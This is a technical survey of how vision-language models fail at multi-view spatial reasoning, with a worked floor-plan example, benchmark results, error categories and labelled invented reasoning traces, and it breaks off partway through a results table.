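# Coherent but geometrically wrong reasoning by vision-language models in multi-view tasks

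## What a question about several views requires

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People often give such a model several images of one scene, for example from the cameras on a car or from a phone held up in two corners of a room, and ask about the scene as a whole, such as which way the camera turned, what stands behind the sofa, or whether the door is on the left of somebody sitting at the desk. Each image is a view, a picture taken from one camera position in one direction. A multi-view task is a question whose answer depends on combining two or more views of the same scene. Many models write out their steps before or along with the answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, can be coherent throughout and still get the geometry wrong.

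*ViewFusion* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning traces that look coherent but rest on an incomplete spatial model. Here, a spatial model is whatever the vision-language model represents about where the objects and cameras are in one shared space. The term comes from cognitive science, where a mental model is the schematic inner layout people use to reason about places they cannot see all at once (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*).

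Tao and colleagues give an example with two photographs of a living room. The model is told that a person sits at the piano facing north, and must work out the direction from the piano to a framed picture. One photograph shows the piano beside a tall window, but the framed picture is hard to make out. The other, taken from a shifted angle, shows the framed picture on its wall. The window and some wall decoration appear in both. A model could describe each photograph perfectly and still be unable to answer, because the answer depends on how the two photographs fit together. *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains a thousand questions that cannot be answered from any single image, and most come with only two images.

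### How several images reach the model

A vision-language model's vision encoder cuts a picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a long row of numbers. A small connecting network then converts these rows into tokens, the units in which a language model takes its input (for text, a token is a word or a piece of one). In the open model for consumer hardware that Meta describes in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a picture of 448 × 448 pixels yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The model merges every 2 × 2 block of patches, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts (encoder, connecting network and language model) and the same merging of four features into one token. Two views of this size and a question therefore reach the language model as one sequence, with 256 tokens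 for the first view, 256 for the second, and then the words of the question.

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from the others, does not by itself account for the order of the tokens. Designers therefore add position codes. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives every token three numbers, t, h and w. For an image patch, h and w are its row and column in the picture, and t is the same for the whole picture. For a word, all three numbers are equal and increase through the text. A token from the second view is thus, in effect, labelled "image 2, row 5, column 11". Two photographs taken from opposite ends of a room get the same labels as two taken a second apart from one tripod. The format does not include the camera positions unless someone types them into the question.

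The models also combine information from different views late in processing. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *TestHallVQA*, examined the code and papers of widely used models to find where one image can first influence the processing of another. In older designs, the encoder handles each image, or each tile of a large image, separately. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL may encode several images in one batch, but a mask stops the tokens of one image from attending to those of another. In both cases, patches showing the same chair in two views cannot influence each other until they are inside the language model, so the language model has to do all the work of relating the views. Yu and Zhang, who were studying exam papers that run over several pages, infer from the design that this delay causes errors, but they did not isolate its effect in an experiment.

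The missing information is the camera pose, meaning the position and direction of the camera that took a view, and it fits into a few numbers. *Cambrian-P* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nine: three for position, four for rotation and two for the field of view. In Muse Glimmer, one view of 256 tokens comes to about 1.7 million numbers, none of them reserved for the pose. Networks built for 3D vision do receive the pose. *Cameras as Relative Positional Encoding* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of supplying it, so that each token has a place in space as well as in a picture. *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (Zhang, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a vision-language model by computing the ray along which the camera saw each pixel and adding an encoding of these rays to the image tokens. This method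 is an exception among vision-language models, and it needs camera poses as input, which the questions in MMSI-Bench and in MindCube, the test set built by Yin and colleagues, do not include.

So the model has to work out the poses from the pictures, which is possible. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Space?* that both people and a conventional program that matches points between images reliably recover how a camera moved from one picture to the next.

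### The four steps

A correct answer to a multi-view question takes four steps, whether or not the model writes them down.

1. Describe each view: which objects it shows, where in the picture each one is, and roughly how far away.
2. Find the correspondences, that is, identify the same physical object or point in different views. In the living room the window is the obvious one.
3. Place the cameras and the objects in one frame of reference. The window's shift between the photographs is a clue to how the camera moved, and once the cameras are in place the framed picture has a position relative to the piano.
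4. Transform to the viewpoint in the question, here that of a pianist who faces north.

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path and Latent State Analysis for Multi-view Visual Spatial Reasoning*, had models follow a similar template, drawn from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models: describe the views, align them, reason about the query, and decide. Their alignment phase covers both matching and placement. These are distinct, since a model can match every object correctly and still put the second camera on the wrong side of the room. According to *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models do not reliably extract either correspondence or scene geometry.

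The steps also switch between two kinds of direction. An egocentric frame gives directions relative to an observer, such as left, right or ahead. An allocentric frame gives directions fixed to the scene, such as north or the axes of a map. Descriptions of views are egocentric, so left and right differ from view to view. Placement needs a frame common to all views, so it is natural to do it allocentrically. The last step often returns to an egocentric frame, usually one that belongs to neither camera. *VIEW2SPACE* (Ke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), whose questions come from simulated scenes with known coordinates, computes spatial relations in frames centred on cameras and on objects. Yin and colleagues make the allocentric layout explicit by having models write a cognitive map, a top-down layout that lists each object with a grid position and, in a fuller version, each camera with its position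 and orientation.

### An example room

An example room contains five objects. On its floor plan, x points east, y points north and distances are in metres. A tall box stands at (−2, 0), a plant at (0, 0), a lamp at (2, 0), a chair at (1, 3) and a bin at (2, −4). The camera for View 1 is at (0, −4), facing north, and the camera for View 2 is at (−5, 0), facing east.

Where an object appears in a view depends on two numbers. Let p be the position of the object and c that of the camera. Let f be the forward vector, an arrow of length 1 in the direction the camera faces, and r the right vector, which is f after a quarter turn clockwise. Then:

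depth = (p − c) · f

sideways offset = (p − c) · r

The dot stands for the product of the two x parts plus the product of the two y parts. Depth is how far ahead of the camera the object lies, and offset is how far to the right it lies (negative for left). The bearing is the angle from straight ahead to the object, positive to the right and negative to the left, and its tangent is offset divided by depth. If the depth is zero, the object is directly beside the camera, at 90 degrees to the right or left. If the depth is negative, the object is behind the camera.

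This is the two-dimensional version of a standard calculation. Deng and colleagues write a camera pose as a rotation and a translation that together convert camera coordinates into world coordinates. The two dot products do the reverse, subtracting the camera's position and then undoing its rotation. A camera in three dimensions has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation. On the floor plan it has only three, which are x, y and heading.

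In View 1, the camera faces north, so f = (0, 1) and r = (1, 0). The vector from the camera to the chair is (1, 3) − (0, −4) = (1, 7). The depth is 1 × 0 + 7 × 1 = 7 and the offset is 1 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 1. The bearing is the angle whose tangent is 1/7, about +8.1 degrees, so the chair appears slightly right of centre.

In View 2, the camera faces east, so f = (1, 0), and its right-hand side points south, so r = (0, −1). The vector from the camera to the same chair is (1, 3) − (−5, 0) = (6, 3). The depth is 6 and the offset is 6 × 0 + 3 × (−1) = −3, which gives a bearing of about −26.6 degrees. The chair is in the left half of this view and the right half of the other, although it has not moved.

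For the bin in View 2, the difference is (2, −4) − (−5, 0) = (7, −4). The depth is 7, the offset is +4 and the bearing about +29.7 degrees. The other values come out the same way:

| Object | Position | View 1: depth, offset, bearing | View 2: depth, offset, bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | (−2, 0) | 4, −2, −26.6° | 3, 0, 0° |
| Plant | (0, 0) | 4, 0, 0° | 5, 0, 0° (behind the box) |
| Lamp | (2, 0) | 4, +2, +26.6° | 7, 0, 0° (behind the box) |
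| Chair | (1, 3) | 7, +1, +8.1° | 6, −3, −26.6° |
| Bin | (2, −4) | 0, +2, +90° (outside the picture) | 7, +4, +29.7° |

View 1 shows, from left to right, the box, plant, chair and lamp, and View 2 shows the chair, box and bin. The bin is missing from View 1 because it stands level with the camera, off to the side. The plant and the lamp are missing from View 2 because they are directly behind the box, which is tall enough to hide them. Ke and colleagues measure such obstruction by tracing rays from points on an object's surface to the camera and calculating the share that other objects block. For the plant and the lamp in View 2, that share is 100 percent.

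A model has to work in the opposite direction, from the pictures to the plan. A bearing alone is not enough, because it leaves the distance open. For example, an object at (−3, 2) would appear in View 1 at −26.6 degrees, just like the box. Suppose the model has also judged the depths correctly, from apparent size or from where things touch the floor, and has matched the box and the chair across the two views. In View 1 the chair is 3 metres further right than the box and 3 metres further away, so the direction from box to chair is 45 degrees to the right of the camera's facing direction. In View 2 the chair is 3 metres further left and 3 metres further away, so the direction is 45 degrees to the left. Since the direction from box to chair is fixed in the room, the second camera must be turned 90 degrees clockwise from the first, so it faces east. The box is 3 metres straight ahead of the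 second camera, so that camera is 3 metres west of the box, at (−5, 0).

Once the second camera has been located, the bin can be located at (2, −4), 7 metres east and 4 metres south of that camera. The lamp appears only in View 1 and the bin only in View 2, but their coordinates give the allocentric answer that the bin is 4 metres due south of the lamp. The egocentric answer for someone standing at the lamp and facing the plant uses f = (−1, 0) and r = (0, 1). The difference from lamp to bin is (0, −4), so the depth is 0 and the offset is −4. The bin is directly to that person's left, although it appears on the right in View 2.

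### Coherent, accurate and faithful traces

Three different things can be good or bad about a reasoning trace. It is coherent if it is free of internal contradiction, accurate if it is true of the scene, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose the question is in which direction from the box the bin lies, and a model writes this (the trace is invented):

> In View 1, which faces north, the chair is to the right of the box. In View 2, the chair is to the left of the box, so View 2 faces the opposite way, south. The bin is to the right of the box in View 2. When you face south, right is west, so the bin is west of the box.

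The reasoning is consistent and the conclusion follows from the earlier steps, but the conclusion is wrong. The bin is 4 metres east and 4 metres south of the box, so the answer is south-east. The error is the inference that View 2 faces south. Left and right can swap after a half turn, but they can also swap after a quarter turn, as the chair shows. The images contain evidence against the inference, since a camera looking south at the box would ordinarily capture the plant beside it, and there is no plant in View 2. Someone who read only the trace would have no reason to think of the plant, because it does not appear there.

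The text of this trace does not show whether it is faithful. The mistaken half turn may have led the model to "west". Or the model may have settled on "west" out of some habit from training and then written steps to fit, in which case correcting the false clause might not change the answer.

Coherence, accuracy and faithfulness therefore require different evidence. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone, but judging accuracy requires the scene, ideally as coordinates. Judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model's computation, such as whether the answer changes when someone alters a step in the reasoning. Xue and colleagues test faithfulness by showing a model the same views again, with its own trace and answer, and having it check whether the answer fits the reasoning. They present this as a test of whether the written reasons match the model's internal decision, but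 it is closer to a test of coherence, because an answer can fit a trace without having come from it. They also warn that written explanations can be fluent but spatially wrong, and that this inflates their scores.

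## How often models fail and which errors dominate

Several later papers report model scores on MMSI-Bench, so it provides the longest record of how often models get multi-view questions wrong. Six 3D vision researchers wrote its 1,000 questions by hand. Yang and colleagues report that the team spent over 300 hours on the work and looked through more than 120,000 images, including indoor scans, driving footage, robot recordings and video from head-worn cameras. Each time, a researcher chose a set of images and wrote a question that needed all of them, with one correct option, three plausible wrong ones and a step-by-step solution. Three other people then reviewed everything and removed questions that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer, or could be answered from a single image or common sense alone.

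The questions follow no template and fall into eleven types. Six types are about the positions of two things relative to each other, where each can be the camera, an object, or a region such as a kitchen. Two are about attributes (measurements and appearance) and two about motion (of the camera and of objects). The last type requires several steps, as in planning a route, and its questions come with up to ten images. All other questions come with exactly two.

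### Scores on MMSI-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 37 models in 2025. GPT-5 did best, with 41.9 percent correct. Five people who had not worked on the questions averaged about 97 percent, and random guessing gives 25 percent. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 30.7 percent. Size helped very little. The 78-billion-parameter version of the open model InternVL3 scored only 1.5 points higher than the 1-billion version. GPT-4o got about 30 percent right with the images and about 22 percent without them. The tests capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, which is tight for a thinking model (one that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers) and may have lowered some models' scores by a few points.

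Scores hardly moved for a while, then rose quickly. *Spatial Tool-Use Elicits Reasoning for Spatial Intelligence* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 45.2 percent and GPT-5.4 at 41.9 percent, no better than GPT-5. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.2 percent for GPT-5.6, 60.0 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 71.0 percent for GPT-6, all without tools. Even Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, gets 50.4 percent. The paper's best result is 74.1 percent, from Gemini 3.8 Flash with software that measures the scene in 3D.

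So the figures of 40 to 45 percent are out of date, but GPT-6 still gets 29 questions in 100 wrong, while people get about 3. Its gains are also uneven. In the table below, the scores for GPT-5 and people come from Yang and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Gong and colleagues.

| Question type | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera–camera position | 43.0 | 47.3 | 73.1 | 95.7 |
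| Camera–object position | 48.8 | 43.0 | 58.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera–region position | 51.8 | 60.2 | 72.3 | 96.4 |
| Object–object position | 35.1 | 48.9 | 61.7 | 98.9 |
| Object–region position | 42.4 | 37.6 | 67.1 | 98.8 |
| Region–region position | 32.1 | 42.0 | 72.8 | 97.5 |
| Measurement | 60.9 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 95.3 |
| Appearance | 36.4 | 39.4 | 69.7 | 98.5 |
| Camera motion | 32.4 | 41.9 | 89.2 | 98.6 |
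| Object motion | 36.8 | 47.4 | 65.8 | 98.7 |
| Multi-step | 42.0 | 37.9 | 75.3 | 97.0 |
| All questions | 41.9 | 45.2 | 71.0 | about 97 |

Camera motion was one of GPT-5's two worst question types but is GPT-6's best by a wide margin. Scores improved least, by about nine points, on questions about where an object lies relative to the camera. These are now GPT-6's worst type, followed by questions about where two objects lie relative to each other. Each type has only about 90 questions on average, so the order of the middle types could easily change in another test, but the 31-point gap between camera motion and camera–object position is too large to reverse easily.

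The images contain the information needed to answer camera–object questions. Qwen3.8-27B answers 36.0 percent of them correctly without tools and 79.1 percent with SpatialClaw, an existing system that lets a model write code to query a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The score with SpatialClaw is well above that of GPT-6 on its own.

Small differences in scores between papers mean little. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 36 and 37 percent in Yang and colleagues' tests and 38.0 percent in Dai and colleagues' table.

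### Other tests of the newest models

The unaided models that Gong and colleagues compare on MMSI-Bench do not include Gemini 4 or any Claude model. Other recent tests cover some of these models but measure somewhat different things.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks. On 3D and multi-view reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6, compared with 94.1 for people. The other five ranged from 77.2 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 75.2 for Claude Fable 5 down to 66.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores pool multi-view questions with other 3D questions, so they don't measure multi-view reasoning alone and can't be compared directly with the 71 percent on MMSI-Bench. The same systems did worse when they had to produce the geometry itself. When reconstructing a scene from several views, even the best had about 2.3 times the error of a specialised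 program.

*Ropedia Xperience 2* (Ropedia Research Team, 2026) reports accuracy by question type on 500 questions based on 20 of the team's laser scans of real rooms and outdoor places. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.6 percent of height questions correctly, 92.8 percent of those on relative position and 91.6 percent of those on depth. It scored 72.3 percent on rotation, 50.0 percent on translation (movement from one place to another) and 27.4 percent on distance, where an answer had to be within 10 centimetres or 10 percent of the true value, whichever was larger. No model tested scored above 34 percent on distance or 55 percent on translation.

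The high scores in this list are less impressive than they look, because the height questions probably require little combining of views. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small older model, gets 85.5 percent of them right, even though its 24.5 percent on MMSI-Bench is no better than guessing. The height questions also raise every model's total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scores higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, 74.2 to 71.8 percent, but the difference is 12 questions. The distance and translation questions are more informative, and the newest model is still wrong on them at least half the time.

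*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a simulated 3D world, where they have up to 100 turns to move a camera, place bricks and thread objects through gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2 percent of the 44 hardest tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84.1 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9 percent, while the other seven models averaged about 26 percent. Only three of the 44 tasks fall under multi-view perception, a category that includes circling a pile of bricks and counting them, including the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all three, Gemini 4 Argon solved one, and the other models solved none. This is thin evidence, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Models in SpaceAct can also take another look when they are unsure, which they cannot do with two photographs. When Shi and colleagues locked the camera, the average score on tasks with a lot of hidden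 structure fell from 58.3 to 37.8 out of 100.

The order of the two leading models also changes between tests. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test, GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9 percent. All the models did worse indoors than outdoors, although the indoor and outdoor routes differ in other ways besides the presence of walls.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than the models that Gong and colleagues, Rasheed and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues tested. These two models may well do better, but these studies' results do not show by how much.

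### Four types of error

A score shows how many answers were wrong but not where the reasoning failed. To find out where, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its steps before answering 100 random questions from MMSI-Bench, then read the results and sorted the errors into four types. The examples below use their cases and the room with the box, plant, lamp, chair and bin.

- Grounding errors happen within a single image. The model misidentifies an object or gets its position in the picture wrong, for instance by putting the chair to the left of the box in View 1.
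- Overlap-matching and scene-reconstruction errors happen between images. The model fails to match things that appear in more than one view, or fails to build the right layout from the matches. In one case a tree stood in both images and the model did not recognise it as the same tree. The invented trace in which View 2 faces south also belongs here: it matches the box and the chair correctly and then turns the second camera the wrong way.
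- Situation-transformation errors are about directions. The model goes wrong when it takes up the position of some other object or person, or when it converts between left and right and compass directions. An example is to put the bin on the right of somebody who stands at the lamp and faces the plant, because it is on the right in View 2.
- Spatial-logic errors are faulty inferences. If A is east of B and B is east of C, then A is east of C, but a model may conclude that it is west. A model may also invent a relation that nothing in the images supports, or judge whether an object is moving by comparing it with another moving object instead of the ground.

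The error types roughly follow the four steps of describing, matching, placing and transforming, except that matching and placing share one type and logic has its own.

Yang and colleagues then extended the count to all 1,000 questions for three models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They had a model assign the labels, using the human-written solution for comparison. Overlap-matching and scene-reconstruction errors were the largest group for all three.

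This result has several limitations. In a check, the automatic labels were right 78 percent of the time. The largest group also combines two different failures. A model that mistakes one tree for two needs better matching, while a model that matches everything but still misplaces the camera needs better geometry. Each wrong answer gets a single label for its main error, so when a model has the wrong layout, the label does not show whether it could have worked out left and right from a correct one. The three models also scored between about 30 and 40 percent, and a model that scores 71 percent may make different kinds of errors.

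### Errors in other tests

*MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) moves the same kind of question to video, with 1,106 questions about 1,278 clips. At the end of 2025 the best model on it, Gemini 3 Pro, got 38.0 percent right and people got 96.4. Its error analysis covers 520 wrong answers from GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B and uses five types:

- Detailed grounding errors, where the model misses or confuses objects or events.
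- ID mapping errors, where it loses track of which object is which from frame to frame.
- Geometric reasoning errors, where it gets relations such as in front of, behind, near or far wrong.
- Prompt alignment errors, where it understands the video but fails to apply a condition or an extra picture in the question.
- Latent logical inference errors, where it misses an unstated clue or a piece of common sense.

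In MMSI-Video-Bench, geometric reasoning errors were the most common overall, especially in questions about scene layout. This seems to agree with MMSI-Bench, but MMSI-Bench uses a single category for identity and geometry errors, which MMSI-Video-Bench separates. The video result therefore shows that, for questions about a layout seen in one continuous clip, geometry is a bigger problem than keeping track of objects. That makes sense, because neighbouring frames look almost alike, so an object is easy to follow from one to the next.

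Questions that span two or more videos are closer to comparing two photographs taken from opposite corners of a room, and their errors rank differently. Latent logical inference errors were the most common, followed by detailed grounding errors. Many of the underlying failures still look like matching failures, since models often did not find the same object in both videos, or found it but did not use it. Many of these would probably count as overlap-matching errors in MMSI-Bench's scheme.

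Both of these counts rely on people or models reading wrong answers and judging what went wrong. Shi and colleagues instead ran an experiment, retesting the three highest-scoring models on eight of the SpaceAct tasks and removing one difficulty at a time. Without help, the models averaged 65.1 points out of 100 and 5.2 collisions per task. With a correct high-level plan, they averaged 80.3 points but had just as many collisions. When they also received the layout in words and the exact 3D position of the object they were moving, they averaged 96.6 points and 0.5 collisions. Four weaker models went from 10.9 points to 35.3 with the plan and to 81.8 with the plan and positions.

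Even the newest models lose many points because they do not know exactly where things are. Shi and colleagues call this a problem of visual grounding, but their term is broader than the grounding errors of MMSI-Bench because it includes combining several views to recover coordinates and hidden parts. Giving the models exact positions removes the need for all of these steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the models misread single views or combine them badly.

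Models still make some errors when they have accurate information about where objects are. Gong and colleagues examined the errors that models with the SpatialClaw tools made on spatial questions. The tools usually gave the right measurement, but the model then flipped the sign of a rotation or read a number in the wrong frame of reference. In other cases it ignored the measurement and relied on a visual estimate. Most of these look like situation-transformation errors. A count that gives each answer only one label would tend to miss them when the layout was also wrong.

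### What a multiple-choice score can hide

With four options, some correct answers are luck. Suppose a model really knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score p is then

p = k + (1 − k) / 4, which gives k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75.

By this formula, GPT-5's score of 41.9 percent means it solved about 23 percent of the questions and guessed the rest. GPT-6's 71.0 percent corresponds to about 61 percent solved, and GPT-4o's roughly 30 percent to only about 7 percent. The formula is crude because models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out two options gets half of such questions right without working out where anything is.

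Models can also do worse than chance. LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 11.6 percent of the multi-step questions in MMSI-Bench right, less than half of what random guessing would give. Some of that shortfall may come from answers in an unusable form. The wrong options may also be well designed. A good wrong option is the answer that a typical mistake leads to, so a model that makes the mistake consistently will choose that option consistently.

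A model may also answer some questions correctly from the wording alone, since sofas tend to face televisions and cars tend to drive forwards. Yang and colleagues tested this by running GPT-4o without the images. It scored slightly below chance overall, so ordinary expectations gave it no overall advantage, though its scores ranged from 12.1 percent on appearance questions to 29.6 percent on region–region questions. This is good evidence about GPT-4o but weaker evidence about GPT-6, which might infer more from the same wording. Later models may also have been trained on some of the questions, which have been around since 2025.

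Some multi-view questions may also be answerable from a single image. In the room from the previous section, "Is the lamp to the right of the plant as seen in View 1?" needs no second view, so a model can answer it without working out how the views fit together. The reviewers of MMSI-Bench used their judgement to remove such questions. *MMSI-Video-Bench* tests for the problem directly by giving GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 1, 10 or 50 frames of each video. Their scores were very low with a single frame, in some cases close to guessing, and rose clearly with more frames. The scores rose much less when the extra frames came from one short stretch of the video than when they were spread over all of it, as expected if the questions depend on seeing the scene from different places.

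## Treating one place as two and matching the wrong objects

Every later step depends on matching objects correctly across views. A model that matches the wrong objects will put the second camera in the wrong place, and the directions it then works out will probably be wrong too, even if its arithmetic is correct. The model may not notice that the views show the same place, and so treat one room as two. Or it may link the views through the wrong object, for instance by mistaking one of two identical chairs for the other. MMSI-Bench puts both errors in the same category as layout errors, so other tests are needed to measure how common each one is.

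### Cues that two views overlap

Chen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-VisiON*, tested whether people and models can tell that two images overlap. They placed simulated cameras sparsely in 3D scans of homes and other buildings and asked, for each pair of images from a building, whether any surface is visible in both. The people who labelled a sample of these pairs used four rules:

- Shared objects: the images overlap if they show the same objects, and show them well enough to work out how the two cameras stood relative to each other.
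- Continuity: one image may show the left end of a sofa and the other the right end, with the two parts fitting together.
- Zoom: one image may be a closer look at part of the other.
- Blank surfaces: if the images share only a plain wall, they count as unconnected, because nothing on the wall identifies it.

The score is the number of overlapping pairs correctly found, divided by the number of pairs that overlap in the answer, in reality, or in both. People scored 0.72, GPT-4o 0.63, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.42 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 0.41. People probably lost some points because of the rule about blank walls. Chen and colleagues computed the correct answers from the geometry of the scans, where a shared blank wall still counts as an overlap.

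Nearly all the difficulty is in pairs with very little overlap. GPT-4o scored 0.97 on pairs that shared at least half of what they showed, 0.92 on pairs that shared between 10 and 50 percent, and 0.34 on the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.14. A model that answered yes to every pair would score 1.00 on the first two groups, because all of those pairs overlap, and Gemini's scores are about what we would expect from a model that answers yes too often. The prompt's instruction to look for a shared part "even if the common visible part is small" may have encouraged this. A low score on the last group can therefore mean that a model merged separate places, as well as that it split one place into two.

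The images do contain the evidence. *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses the internal features of VGGT, a network built to reconstruct 3D geometry from images. On one of the two sets of scans, the classifier scores above the human score of 0.72, and its advantage is greatest where the images overlap least.

### Changing appearance, look-alikes and hidden objects

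After identifying that two views overlap, the model still has to decide which object is which. In the example room, the camera for View 1 is south and slightly east of the box, so it captures the south side and a strip of the east side. The camera for View 2 is directly west of the box and captures only the west side. If the box is square to the walls, no point on its sides appears in both pictures. A program that compares small patches of the images would find nothing on the box to match, except by mistake. The model has to match the box by its shape, colour and surroundings.

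The objects' apparent size and order also change between views. An object's height in the picture is inversely proportional to its depth, so the box, at a depth of 4 metres in View 1 and 3 metres in View 2, looks a third taller in View 2. The chair goes from 7 metres to 6 and looks only a sixth taller. It also moves from the right of the box to the left, so the order of objects is a poor guide to whether they are the same ones.

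*Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) splits the matching of a single point into steps. The model finds a point in one image from an instruction (where to grip a chair, for example), judges whether the other image shows that point, and then locates it in that image. When a few candidate points were marked in the other image, people chose correctly 97.4 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3 percent. When they had to give the coordinates instead, people were right 93.6 percent of the time and Gemini was right 16.4 percent. The best general-purpose model at giving coordinates, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, reached 39.3 percent.

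Poor matching explains only some of this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 32.9 percent of the time when pointing at something in a single image, compared with 79.5 percent for people, so it has trouble giving precise coordinates even when there is nothing to match. The 60.3 percent score is a better measure of its matching. Models also did worse on parts of objects, such as the handle of a cup, than on whole objects.

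Look-alikes cause the opposite error, in which two different things are mistaken for one. In *Doppelgangers*, Cai, Tung and colleagues (2023) call this the Big Ben problem, after the London clock tower with four nearly identical sides. A conventional reconstruction program finds many matching patches between photographs of different sides and merges several sides into one. Indoors, a robot can confuse two offices with the same furniture. The details that distinguish look-alikes tend to be small (a sculpture, individual bricks) or in the background.

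Conventional programs usually miss these clues because they treat enough matching patches as proof that two images show the same thing, and seldom check for parts that should match but don't. Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish images of the same thing from images of similar things. It did poorly when given only the two images, but much better when also given the positions of all the distinctive points and of those that had been matched, which show where matches are missing. Their subject was conventional 3D reconstruction, but a vision-language model shown a row of identical office chairs needs the same kind of negative evidence.

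An object may also be missing from a view because something stands in front of it, as the box stands in front of the plant and the lamp in View 2. Ke and colleagues trained small models on simulated scenes and measured how well they located objects as other objects hid more of each one. Accuracy fell slowly until the relevant objects were about 70 percent hidden, averaged over the views, and then dropped sharply. Chen and Guo (2026), in *TriViewBench*, asked models how many objects are completely invisible in one view, which can be worked out only from the other views. Eighteen models averaged just under 50 percent accuracy in scenes with up to five objects and about 28 percent in scenes with six to ten.

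### The count in the example room

Counting is a simple test of correspondence, because the total depends on how many objects the views share. Let S1 be the set of objects in View 1 (box, plant, chair, lamp) and S2 the set in View 2 (chair, box, bin). The number of different objects is the size of their union:

|S1 ∪ S2| = |S1| + |S2| − |S1 ∩ S2| = 4 + 3 − 2 = 5

The 2 stands for the box and the chair, which appear in both views. A model can get the 4 and the 3 by looking at one picture at a time, but it can get the 2 only by matching objects between the views.

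A model that takes the room for two places subtracts nothing and answers 7. Its reasoning trace might read as follows (this trace and the next two are invented):

> View 1 shows a box, a plant, a chair and a lamp, so there are four objects. View 2 shows a chair, a box and a bin, so there are three. The chair is to the right of the box in View 1 and to the left of it in View 2, so these are two separate parts of the home with similar furniture. In total there are 4 + 3 = 7 objects.

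All the statements in this trace about the individual pictures are true. The stated reason for treating them as different places seems sensible only if one overlooks that a camera can move.

A model may instead accept that the room is one place and then take the larger of the two counts, which gives 4:

> Both images show the same room. View 1 is the more complete view and contains four objects: a box, a plant, a chair and a lamp. View 2 shows the room from the side, where the box blocks part of the scene. I should not count the same objects twice. There are 4 objects.

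This trace is right about the room, the blocked view and the danger of counting twice. It leaves out the bin. Joining the views through the wrong object can lead to the same answer:

> Both images show the same room. The chair and the box appear in both. The round container on the right of View 2 is the pot of the plant from View 1. Only the lamp is missing from View 2, because the box hides it. There are 4 objects.

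A model that has judged the depths can rule this match out by comparing distances. The distance between two stationary objects does not depend on the camera. In View 1 the plant is 2 metres from the box. In View 2 the container is 4 metres to the right of the box and 4 metres further from the camera, which puts it about 5.7 metres from the box. The correct match passes this test, since the box and the chair are about 4.2 metres apart in both views.

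The false match also implies the wrong orientation for the second camera. In View 1, the direction from the box to the plant is 90 degrees to the right of the camera's facing direction. In View 2, the direction from the box to the container is 45 degrees to the right. If the plant and the container were one object, the second camera would have turned 45 degrees clockwise and would face north-east. But the chair and the box together show that it turned 90 degrees and faces east. Conventional programs use such conflicts to reject bad matches. They calculate a camera movement from each of many small sets of matches and keep the movement that fits most of the matches.

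However, a model can reach the correct total with wrong matches. If it mistakes the bin for the plant and fails to recognise the chair, it still finds two shared objects, subtracts 2 and answers 5.

### Counting in OneScene-Bench

Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, built a test around this union. It has 1,300 questions about pairs of views taken from recordings of real places, and people checked every one. Of these, 700 ask how many different objects of some kind the two views show. They fall into three groups:

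- Complete overlap (200 questions): both views show the same objects.
- Subset overlap (300 questions): one view shows everything that the other does, and more.
- Complementary views (200 questions): each view shows at least one object that the other lacks.

In the complete and subset groups, the larger single-view count is the right answer, so a model can answer correctly without matching objects across views. The example room belongs to the complementary group, where the larger count is always too low.

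Across the twelve models Suhas and colleagues tested, accuracy ranged from 45.5 to 81.5 percent on complete overlap, 26.7 to 76.7 percent on subset overlap, and 4.5 to 50.0 percent on complementary views. Every model did worst on complementary views. The table gives results for eight of the models. It also includes their scores on the benchmark's two other tasks, in which models judge which of two objects is nearer to a third and whether two views contradict each other.

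| Model | Complete | Subset | Complementary | Nearer object | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 | 89.7 | 49.0 |
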